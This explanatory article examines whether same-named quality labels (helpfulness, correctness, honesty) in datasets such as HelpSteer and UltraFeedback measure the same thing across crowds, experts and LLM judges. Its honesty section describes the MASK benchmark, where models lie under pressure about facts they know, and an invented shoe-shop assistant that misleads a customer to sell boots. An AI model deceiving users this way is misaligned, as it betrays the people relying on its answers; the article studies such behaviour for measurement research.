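# When quality labels with the same name measure different things: helpfulness, correctness and honesty across crowds, experts and LLM judges

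## What quality labels are and what it means for one to be valid

Two public datasets for training language models, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, each have a column of scores named "helpfulness". About 200 annotators in the United States assigned the scores in HelpSteer, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 assigned those in UltraFeedback.

A quality label is a judgement of how good a model's answer to a prompt is, recorded as a number or a choice. Developers use these labels to train and compare language models. Some labels cover a single named quality, or attribute, such as correctness, honesty or verbosity. Others record which answer is better overall. The same few names recur across datasets, and a developer who pools columns with matching names assumes, perhaps wrongly, that "helpfulness" is the same quality in each. Psychologists faced the same problem long ago with tests of intelligence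 and personality, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### How people and models produce labels

An absolute rating places one answer on a scale. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had a model built at NVIDIA write four answers to each of about 10,500 prompts, then asked annotators to score each answer separately from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One reason for not comparing answers was that comparing every pair takes more judgments. Four answers need four ratings but six comparisons, and ten answers need ten ratings but 45 comparisons.

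In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of "3" means, but the choice doesn't show how good either answer is, and both may be poor.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) falls somewhere between these methods. It used GPT-4 to score answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale for each score. But GPT-4 was given all four answers to a prompt at once to keep its scoring consistent, so the scores are partly comparative even though they look absolute.

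The source of a set of labels is the people or models that produce them, together with the instructions they follow. The three main kinds are crowds, experts and LLM judges. A crowd consists of paid raters without special knowledge of the subject, though they may be trained. HelpSteer's contractors, for example, took an English assessment and a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample answers. Experts, such as physicians or programmers, rate answers in their own field. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), the prompt usually contains the rubric, meaning the written instructions that define the label and its score levels. Because instructions are part of the source, the same crowd with a new rubric counts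 here as a new source.

The two teams disagreed about which source of labels to trust. Cui and colleagues chose GPT-4 because they could collect more AI feedback cheaply and its quality should improve as models do. Wang and colleagues found such labels hard to trust, especially when no human had checked them. They also warned that their own labels probably reflect what people in the United States find helpful.

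Most labels end up in a reward model, a model that learns from them to score new answers. It is typically a language model with an added output, a reward head, that produces a number. With absolute ratings, training pushes that number towards the rater's score. With pairwise choices, training usually relies on the formula

$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores the reward model gives to answers $a$ and $b$. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. The finished reward model can then pick the best of several candidate answers, or steer the training of another model through reinforcement learning, in which that model produces answers and shifts towards the kind that score well. Cui and colleagues did both.

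The trained model will produce more of whatever the labels measure, regardless of what they are called. Designers must also choose how many heads to give the reward model. Wang and colleagues gave each attribute its own head. Cui and colleagues averaged GPT-4's four scores into a single target in one version of their reward model. ArmoRM, a later reward model, kept HelpSteer's helpfulness scores separate from UltraFeedback's.

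### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is the quality that someone intends a score to measure, as distinct from the score itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it for psychology as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". For quality labels, the attribute belongs to answers rather than people. Cronbach and Meehl held that the question of construct validity arises whenever no outside criterion fully defines the quality. This is the case for helpfulness and sometimes for correctness, since an arithmetic problem has an answer key but a request for career advice does not.

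Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same answer agree, whatever the ratings measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this vocabulary to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. One of their examples is a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although few teachers change that much in a year. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on stability over time, but for quality labels, agreement between different raters matters at least as much.

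Construct validity is the degree to which scores can be read as measuring the construct they are named after. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it comes in degrees and never as a simple pass. The gap between the two ideas is easiest to see in the way they write a measurement, as a true value plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

The average of many measurements approaches $h$ only if the errors average to zero. If every rater adds a point for a confident tone, averaging a thousand ratings won't remove that point, however closely the raters agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, treats this kind of systematic error as a problem of validity and random error as a problem of reliability.

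A thermometer stuck at one reading is an extreme case of a measure that is perfectly repeatable but useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare LLM judges to this thermometer and test how well the comparison fits. They edited scientific claims, changing only the wording in some and whether the claim went beyond its evidence in others. Human annotators decided which way the correct verdict moved. Across seven judges, at settings chosen to make them about equally steady, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but moved after only 31.9% of the edits that should have moved it. The study tested judgments of overclaiming, so the figures do not carry over to helpfulness, but they do show that a steady judge can still miss many changes that matter.

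How to fix a quality label depends on whether it lacks reliability or validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) makes this point about measures of bias, and it also applies to labels. If helpfulness labels are unreliable, the idea behind them may still be sound, and collecting more ratings per answer could fix them. More ratings will not make invalid labels valid, although the labels may turn out to be a decent measure of something else, such as politeness.

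The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose work Jacobs and Wallach draw on, treated validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used rather than of the test itself. He also counted the consequences of using the scores as part of the evidence for validity. On this view, UltraFeedback's helpfulness column could be valid as a record of what GPT-4 prefers under a certain rubric and much less valid as an estimate of what users find useful, so it makes little sense to call the column valid or invalid outright.

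Two kinds of evidence matter most when labels share names. Convergent validity is evidence that different sources rating the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that ratings of different constructs can be told apart. Ratings of different constructs can still correlate, since a wrong answer is usually an unhelpful one too, but Jacobs and Wallach say that two measures should correlate only as far as their constructs are related. Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example with both kinds of evidence, in which a test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern makes it reasonable to say the test measures proneness to anxiety rather than academic ambition.

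Agreement alone is limited evidence of validity, because two measures can share the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. It counts new arrests as reoffending, so its scores would probably correlate well with those of any other tool that counts arrests, and the correlation would hide the difference between arrests and crimes. A crowd and an LLM judge might similarly agree because both favour long answers. Baltes and colleagues conclude that agreement among several human and LLM judges raises confidence but doesn't prove that any one of them is valid.

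When two tests of the same construct correlate less than expected, Cronbach and Meehl write, the correlation doesn't show whether the problem is in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. They also objected to treating a psychiatrist's rating as the standard for a test of rigidity before anyone had shown that the rating was the better measure. Psychologists first validated the Binet intelligence scale against schoolteachers' judgements, but by 1955 they trusted the scale more than the teachers. By this argument, human labels shouldn't automatically be trusted over an LLM judge's, and the judge shouldn't be trusted more just because it is consistent.

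### The jingle and jangle fallacies

The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter et al., 2024) traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1904 book on mental measurement. The reverse, assuming that two things are different because they have different names, is the jangle fallacy. The paper traces it to Truman Kelley in 1927, who used "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example.

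Psychological tests often share names. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* reports that one database of tests holds 15 different instruments called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". A shared name doesn't show that two instruments measure the same thing, and sometimes their scores barely correlate. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* describes two standard tests, both named "reading comprehension", whose scores correlated at 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another. These figures may exaggerate the difference between the tests, because the studies used average to very skilled readers and a narrow range of ability lowers any correlation, but they are still very low for two tests of the same skill.

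Quality labels may also include a case of jangle. Open Assistant, an older dataset rated by volunteers, has a column named "quality", which Wang and colleagues describe as the closest match to their own "helpfulness". They nonetheless trained separate heads for the two. Jingle leads developers to merge labels that should be kept separate, while jangle leads them to separate labels that could have shared their data. According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists have paid more attention to jangle, partly because standard statistical tools detect redundant measures fairly easily.

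### Five ways in which same-named labels can differ

Two columns with the same name may disagree for quite different reasons, only some of which concern the construct.

1. The definition given. One word can head two descriptions. HelpSteer's guidelines asked how useful and helpful the response was overall, while Cui and colleagues describe helpfulness as giving "useful and correct answers", which already includes correctness. Names can even trade places. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reprints UltraFeedback's instructions for the models that write the answers, and under "truthfulness" it has the text about admitting uncertainty, which Cui and colleagues call honesty, with the text about factual accuracy under "honesty". This may be a mere slip in an appendix. Where raters do follow different definitions, the difference is one of construct.

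2. What the rater notices. One rater checks a date and finds it wrong; another reads past it. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, let annotators flag that they could not verify key information. The intended construct is the same for both raters, so this is not a difference of construct in the strict sense. If the misses are haphazard, they lower reliability. If they are regular, as when a crowd cannot recognise a wrong drug dose and a physician can, they damage validity: the crowd's "correctness" becomes a measure of how correct an answer looks, and the two columns measure different things in practice.

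3. How the rater weighs what is noticed. Two people may both see that an answer is accurate and curt, and one gives it a 4 and the other a 2. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had GPT models read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and predict each fan's own rating from 0 to 10. The best set-up came within one point 69% of the time. In their earlier work on the same surveys, 86% of the large errors were too low, mostly for fans who complained of queues or parking and had enjoyed themselves anyway. The comments contained what the fans had noticed, and not how little it mattered to them. The researchers work for the company whose platform ran the analysis, and they concede that a habit in the models of punishing negative words could produce the same pattern. Systematic differences in weighing are differences of construct wherever the rubric leaves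 the weights open, as "helpful overall" does, because the raters' weights then complete the definition.

4. How the rater uses the scale. Some raters are severe and some lenient. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that language models bunch their scores on a few favourite values. Wang and colleagues rescaled Open Assistant's scores to run from 0 to 4 like their own, which lines up the ends of the scales and leaves open whether a 3 means the same on both. Thorndike had a similar complaint about a spelling test that gave every word equal credit. In extracts from the 1904 book in *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria*, 30 of about 120 children misspell "certainly" and only one misspells "because". Scale use is not a difference of construct. If two raters put all the answers in the same order, a suitable conversion of the numbers reconciles them, except where bunching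 has erased distinctions for good.

5. Which prompts and answers the raters saw. HelpSteer's prompts average about 2,500 characters, since many include a text to summarise or rewrite, and its answers about 500, all from one model. UltraFeedback's prompts average 185 tokens (word fragments of roughly four characters in English) and its answers 305, from a pool of 17 models that ran from small open ones to GPT-4. One rater with one rubric would produce different averages and different correlations on these two collections. If nearly every answer in a set is accurate, for instance, accuracy cannot explain much about which ones are helpful. This is not a difference of construct either, with one complication: Wang and colleagues point out that what makes an answer helpful varies with the task, so a change of prompts can bring a change of weights with it.

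HelpSteer and UltraFeedback may well differ in all five respects at once, and because they contain different answers, their ratings can't be compared answer by answer. Separating the causes requires studies that hold some of them constant. When several sources rate the same answers, the choice of prompts and answers can't explain their differences. Comparing rankings instead of raw scores removes much of the effect of scale use, and giving one rater two rubrics isolates the effect of the definition. What raters notice and how they weigh it are the hardest to separate, because a rater who missed an error may give the same score as one who saw it and didn't mind.

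## What the written rubrics ask raters to judge

Of the five ways same-named labels can differ, the definition is the easiest to check, because many dataset builders publish their rater instructions. The HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 papers include their guidelines, but those for UltraFeedback must be pieced together.

Cui and colleagues printed GPT-4's scoring instructions for only one of their four labels, instruction-following. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a later project that builds similar datasets with newer models, reprints a full set. A software library called distilabel also has its own version of the prompts by Cui and colleagues. The score levels in the two versions are nearly identical, but other parts differ:

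- For helpfulness, ActiveUltraFeedback lists three things to consider: relevance, useful background and concision. The distilabel version has no such list.
- For honesty, ActiveUltraFeedback gives a 4 to an answer that makes subtle mistakes and expresses vague doubt. In distilabel only the title of that level hints at this case.
- For truthfulness, distilabel has the judge record which types of error occur. ActiveUltraFeedback only has it bear them in mind.
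- ActiveUltraFeedback's judge sees one answer at a time and returns a bare number, whereas GPT-4 originally saw four answers together and explained each score.

Either version may differ from what GPT-4 originally received, so the table below includes only what the two have in common. "Hallucination" here means made-up or unsupported content.

| Label | Dataset and scale | What the rater judges | Top score | Bottom score |
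|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 (0–4) | How useful the answer is overall | Fits the spirit of the request completely | Misses the essence of what the user wanted |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback (1–5) | Correctness and informativeness | Accurate, in-depth and comprehensive | Significantly inaccurate, however comprehensive |
| Correctness | HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 (0–4) | Whether the answer is true and covers everything required | Nothing false and nothing necessary missing | All wrong, irrelevant, or no attempt at the task |
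| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback (1–5) | How much of the answer is hallucinated | No hallucination | Completely hallucinated |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback (1–5) | Whether the answer's confidence matches its correctness | Correct and confident, or precise about possible mistakes | Confident and entirely wrong |

### Helpfulness

Both rubrics describe helpfulness as overall quality, but they score it differently. HelpSteer's levels describe how well an answer serves the user's aim and don't mention accuracy. UltraFeedback's levels depend first on accuracy. Answers with significant or confusing errors get a 1 or a 2, however much useful material they contain, and accurate answers get a 3, 4 or 5 depending on how much information they add. A long recipe with one confusing mistake could count as mostly helpful with room for improvement, which is HelpSteer's second-highest score, but get UltraFeedback's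 second-lowest.

The rubrics can also disagree about answers with no errors. In a worked example from *HelpSteer2*, the user supplies a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The guidelines give a 4 for helpfulness to the answer "No" and a 3 to "There are no religious comments in the paragraph", presumably because the user asked for one word. UltraFeedback reserves its top two levels for extensive or in-depth information, so a reply that also explained what the paragraph was about might well score higher than a bare "No". ActiveUltraFeedback's line about concision would count against the longer reply, but nothing in the distilabel version would.

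Other UltraFeedback labels may be closer to HelpSteer's helpfulness than UltraFeedback's own helpfulness label is. Its instruction-following label covers "alignment between output and intent", which is close to HelpSteer's idea of fitting what the user was looking for. GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10, after writing a critique that could cover all four qualities. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so a developer who matched columns by meaning might choose UltraFeedback's overall score over its helpfulness column.

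In an influential proposal from the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) argued that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Their notes on helpfulness also include being concise, asking for missing details and redirecting ill-informed requests, such as one from a user who wants to build a website in assembly language. HelpSteer has a separate label for verbosity, and HelpSteer2's guidelines put the failure to address a false premise under correctness. An answer that corrects a user's misunderstanding could therefore be rated as more helpful in one scheme and more correct in another.

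Askell and colleagues wrote those notes to explain their goals. Their raters saw much shorter instructions, typically a request to pick the most helpful and honest response. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to test training methods, not to prescribe what "helpful" means, so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the word "as they see fit". At each turn of a conversation, the workers picked the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. If one reply was more useful and the other more candid, each worker had to decide which quality mattered more.

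Wang and colleagues called it "intellectually unsatisfying" to collect preferences without specifying the reasons behind them, and warned that models trained on such data could learn to favour length over substance. Their four narrower attributes improve on this. But they define helpfulness as "how useful and helpful the overall response is", which is nearly circular, so their annotators also had to supply much of the term's meaning.

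Developers have pooled the data despite these differences. Cui and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on about 340,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, about 118,000 from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues, and others from two more datasets. They therefore fitted a single reward score to both GPT-4's judgments using detailed rubrics and crowdworkers' own interpretations of "helpful".

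### Correctness and truthfulness

HelpSteer's correctness label covers both truth and completeness. An answer gets the top score only if it contains nothing false and leaves out nothing necessary. An accurate answer with a small gap gets a 3, and an answer with a minor hallucination gets a 2. HelpSteer2's guidelines call the label "Correctness/Completeness", but the score levels are unchanged and the dataset still calls the scores "correctness".

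Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One of the answers just repeats the passage's first sentence. It doesn't contradict the passage, but under the guidelines it scores only 1 out of 4 for correctness. The same answer should get the full 5 on UltraFeedback's truthfulness scale, which has no penalty for omissions. Treating correctness and truthfulness as the same quality would therefore mix labels that disagree about accurate but incomplete answers.

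*HelpSteer2*'s score from 0 to 4 does not distinguish a wrong answer from one that is merely incomplete. Its annotators could partly separate the two by ticking boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and failure to deal with a false premise.

The difference is even larger for an answer of "I don't know". Such an answer contains no hallucination, so on a literal reading it gets a 5 for truthfulness. On HelpSteer's correctness scale it gets a 0 because it makes no attempt at the task, and a completely fabricated answer also gets a 0. HelpSteer2's guidelines have a separate rule for one version of this problem. If a task needs internet access, an answer that declines for lack of it should rate higher than one that makes up facts. The rule doesn't specify which labels should reflect this.

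HelpSteer's worked examples may also encourage annotators to give helpfulness and correctness similar scores. The papers for the two datasets print seven rated answers in total, and the two scores differ by at most one point in each answer. Both sets of guidelines contained other examples, so the printed ones may not be typical.

### Honesty

The definitions of honesty differ most. Cui and colleagues describe it in their paper as knowing what one does and does not know, and expressing uncertainty. But in the scoring instructions, honesty means that how confident an answer sounds matches how correct it is. Words such as "I guess" and "probably" count as signs of uncertainty, as do refusals and stated confidence scores. An answer with none of these signs counts as confident.

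Hedged wording in an answer is weak evidence of real doubt in this dataset, because Cui and colleagues prompted some of the models to express doubt. In their sample prompt for honest answers, they recommended "I guess" and "probably". To let GPT-4 check whether an answer's confidence was justified, they planned to assess honesty on questions from two collections with reference answers.

The five levels of the honesty rubric combine confidence and correctness as follows, using ActiveUltraFeedback's fuller wording:

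| | Entirely wrong | Major errors | Minor errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sounds uncertain | 2 | 3 | 4, or 5 if precise about the doubt | 4 |

An answer of "I don't know" gets a 3. Correctness can raise the score by up to four points, while expressing doubt usually changes it by one, so the label largely measures correctness.

The rubric also has an odd consequence for a model that is unsure of itself. Suppose that its answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and is otherwise entirely wrong. Its expected honesty scores are

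$$\text{confident: } 5p+1(1-p)=1+4p$$

$$\text{hedged: } 4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$$

$$\text{"I don't know": } 3$$

All three equal 3 when $p$ is one half. Above that point the model scores best by sounding certain, and below it by declining to answer, so hedging never beats both alternatives. A model that is right 80% of the time would average 4.2 if it sounded certain and 3.6 if it added "probably", even though "probably" describes what it knows more accurately. This holds only if answers are either right or entirely wrong and the judge follows the levels literally. Still, a developer who trained a model to maximise this score could discourage the expressions of uncertainty that the label is supposed to reward.

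Askell and colleagues define honesty more broadly. They require accurate information and also calibration, which means that a model should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A rater can't judge calibration from a single answer because it is a property of many answers taken together. They also want a model to be honest about its own capabilities and, where possible, its internal state. Imitating "a seemingly humble and honest expert" isn't enough for them, and a model that adds "I guess" because a prompt recommended it could fairly be described as doing that. HelpSteer2 has no honesty label, and its annotators skipped questions about the assistant's own identity and characteristics, so its scores provide little evidence about this kind of honesty.

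A definition can lose parts when other people restate it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Askell and colleagues' idea of honesty as giving accurate information, including about the assistant itself. In this summary, an honest assistant reveals its identity when asked and doesn't feign mental states. The summary leaves out calibration, so its version of honesty is close to correctness with some requirements about how an assistant presents itself.

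A fourth definition separates honesty from correctness completely. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as lying when it contradicts its own belief, intending that someone accept the statement as true. Under this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a popular misconception is inaccurate but honest, and even a very knowledgeable model is dishonest if it knows the truth and states something else.

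To measure this, Ren and colleagues needed to know what a model believes. They used the model's answers to neutral questions as a stand-in:

1. They gave the model a prompt with an incentive to make a false statement about a checkable fact, for example in a press statement.
2. They asked it about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions to check that the belief was consistent.
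3. An LLM judge worked out which position each reply took, and a program compared the statement made under pressure with the belief. Comparing the belief with the true answer gave a separate accuracy score.

Ren and colleagues argue that many honesty benchmarks really measure accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good discriminant evidence that accuracy and honesty in this sense are different constructs, and that a ranking of models by accuracy can be a poor guide to their honesty. The negative correlation doesn't show that scale causes lying, because the models came from several developers with different training methods.

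MASK counts evasive replies separately from lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score on the final measure. It also leaves out deception by omission. Its automated results matched those from hand labelling in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases. Some philosophers and researchers may also doubt that consistent answers amount to beliefs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this debate but set it aside.

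A rater who sees only a prompt and an answer can't judge honesty in this sense, because the same words could be a lie from one model and a sincere mistake from another. GPT-4 saw only the answers when it assigned UltraFeedback's honesty scores, so the scores can't measure this kind of honesty, however carefully GPT-4 followed its instructions.

### The same wrong answer with and without a hedge

An invented example shows how far the definitions can pull apart. A shoe shop has told its AI assistant to sell as many suede boots as possible, and a customer asks whether untreated suede is waterproof. It isn't. Three different models reply:

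- The first replies, "Yes, suede is waterproof." It gives the same answer when asked neutrally, so it is sincerely mistaken.
- The second replies, "I think suede is probably waterproof." When asked neutrally, it answers correctly that suede is not waterproof.
- The third replies, "I don't know." It also answers correctly when asked neutrally.

A literal reading of the rubrics gives roughly these results:

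| Label | Confident and wrong | Hedged and wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness (0–4) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| HelpSteer2 correctness (0–4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness (1–5) | 1 | 1 | No level fits |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness (1–5) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| UltraFeedback honesty (1–5) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| MASK honesty | Honest | Lie | Evasive |

UltraFeedback's honesty rubric ranks the hedged answer above the confident one, and MASK reverses the order. MASK's judge might find "probably" too vague to count as a definite claim and class the hedged answer as evasive instead of a lie. Even then, the confident answer would be the only one of the three that MASK classes as honest.

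Askell and colleagues' definition doesn't settle which of the two wrong answers should rank higher. Both are inaccurate. The confident one also fails to express any uncertainty, while the hedged one gives the customer a false impression of what the model knows. The definition includes no weights for these failures, so someone would have to decide which is worse.

If a developer merged both sets of honesty verdicts into training labels under one name, the reward model would be trained on contradictory labels for the two wrong answers. The disagreement over "I don't know" is instead between correctness and truthfulness, which have different names, so a careful developer has at least some warning that a 0 on one and a 5 on the other might both be right.

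### What the instructions leave open

Raters usually have more guidance than the published guidelines. When early ratings for *HelpSteer2* showed low agreement, its creators worked with their contractor to clarify how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Agreement then rose considerably, though stricter quality checks also contributed. Annotators also rated two answers to each prompt in sequence, whereas HelpSteer's annotators had rated each answer independently. The levels for helpfulness were the same in both datasets, but HelpSteer2's annotators could easily compare the second answer with the first.

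A paper's description of a label can also differ from the instructions given to raters. Wang and colleagues describe complexity as the "intellectual depth" of an answer, but their guidelines define it by vocabulary and sentence structure. Under those guidelines, a plain explanation of a difficult idea would get a low complexity score, which someone who read only the paper could easily mistake for a lack of depth.

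LLM judges can depart from their instructions too. Cui and colleagues give an example where a user asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. GPT-4 was supposed to rate how well each answer followed the instruction, meaning whether it met the user's goal and any restrictions. It gave a 3 to a short answer, partly for lacking detail, and a 5 to a much longer one with four numbered guidelines. The user hadn't asked for detail, so these instruction-following scores seem to have measured informativeness. One example can't show how often this happened.

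The same caution applies to human raters. HelpSteer2's levels for helpfulness don't mention accuracy, yet its helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94. Annotators may have reasoned that users want accurate answers, or they may have based both scores on a general impression of each answer. The guidelines are consistent with both explanations because they don't show how annotators reached their scores, only what they were asked to judge.

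## Crowds, experts and LLM judges rating the same answers

Researchers can see how raters apply their instructions by having several sources rate the same answers. In the MultiPref dataset, crowdworkers and experts compared the same pairs of answers, about 10,000 in all, and four people judged each pair. They picked the better answer and marked it as slightly or significantly better, or declared a tie. The 189 raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and their education helped determine who counted as an expert.

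*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the overall choices in MultiPref. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was low for both MultiPref (0.268) and HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores (0.389). The MultiPref figure pools all four raters, so it doesn't show whether crowdworkers disagree with experts more than they disagree with each other, which a developer would need to know before merging crowd and expert labels.

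### Correcting for chance

Raters who ignored the answers completely would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the statistic behind Zhang and colleagues' figures, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of answers as correct. If they chose those answers at random, they would still agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. Zhang and colleagues used a weighted version, which gives partial credit when raters choose similar labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better".

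In an early check on UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time and with their majority vote 68.6%. With three possible outcomes, chance agreement is about 33%, so the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is roughly 0.40 and 0.53, respectively. Agreement with the majority is higher because voting cancels out some of the individual annotators' mistakes and quirks. For the same reason, a judge can agree with a majority more often than two people agree with each other, even if it is no better a rater than either of them.

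An LLM judge's measured agreement with humans can change a great deal depending on which human reference is used. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. The review also includes a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the judges had raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They estimate that chance agreement on MT-Bench is about one third, and at that level 85% raw agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78.

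The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues left out pairs that the human raters called ties when calculating raw agreement, but apparently included them in kappa. If so, judges and humans often disagreed about which answers were equally good, and the raw figure doesn't show it. The results on RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, support this explanation. The best judge there had 95.6% raw agreement, which should give a kappa of about 0.91 if chance agreement is one half, close to the reported 0.90.

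### Lay raters, experts and judges on emotional support

One recent study includes all three kinds of source. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It wrote one reply with no special instructions, one as a close friend and one as a therapist. The raters then looked for three constructs:

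- Soothe: the reply comforts the user.
- Reframe: it offers another way to see the situation.
- Endorse: it agrees with the user's account of what happened and who was in the wrong.

Each construct combined three behaviours. Raters decided whether each behaviour was present and, if so, scored its strength from 1 to 4. Two experts from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies. Two LLM judges and 94 lay adults rated those replies and 30 more, with about three lay raters per reply.

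| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge with LLM judge | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay rater with lay rater | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The figures are weighted kappas, except for the comparison between lay raters, which uses a similar measure called an intraclass correlation.

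People agreed least on the Endorse construct. Of the 30 cases where both experts saw an endorsing behaviour, a majority of lay raters saw it in only 18. Where both experts found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed in 86% of cases. This pattern suggests that lay raters had a higher threshold for endorsement than the experts. They also worked from a simplified rubric, which may partly explain the difference.

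Lay raters also scored the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist replies 2.78, a negligible difference. Yet in the full set of about 9,000 replies, the friend replies endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less. A lay helpfulness score is therefore a poor guide to whether a reply endorses the user's view. The experts didn't rate helpfulness, so we don't know whether they would have scored it differently.

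### Correcting for unreliable ratings

At first sight, the table suggests that lay raters and experts come closest to sharing a construct for Soothe and differ most on Endorse. But random errors lower the agreement between two sources even when both measure the same thing. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be without those errors by using the correction for attenuation:

$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}}$$

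Suppose a crowd's helpfulness scores and an LLM judge's correlate at 0.50, and their reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.90. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to 0.50 / √(0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.68. Noise explains part of the disagreement, but 0.68 is still well below 1, so the two sets of scores probably measure somewhat different things.

The reliabilities must match the scores in use. An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If $r$ is the typical correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is

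$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For MultiPref's four raters, a typical agreement of 0.268 gives an average with a reliability of about 0.59.

This also explains an odd result in Chi and colleagues' table. On Endorse, the judges agreed with the expert average at 0.63 and 0.65, although the experts agreed with each other at only 0.40. Averaging two experts raises reliability from 0.40 to about 0.57, so a judge that measured the same construct without error could correlate at most about 0.76 (the square root of 0.57) with the average. As Chi and colleagues note, the judges' higher figures don't mean that they outperformed the experts.

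A rough calculation for the lay and expert averages changes the picture considerably:

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Reliability of lay average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reliability of expert average | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Corrected agreement | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the result for Endorse mainly shows that the data are too noisy for a precise estimate. But it does mean the low observed figure of 0.41 is weak evidence that lay raters and experts were measuring different things. Soothe and Reframe are better candidates for a real difference, even though the two groups agreed more on them.

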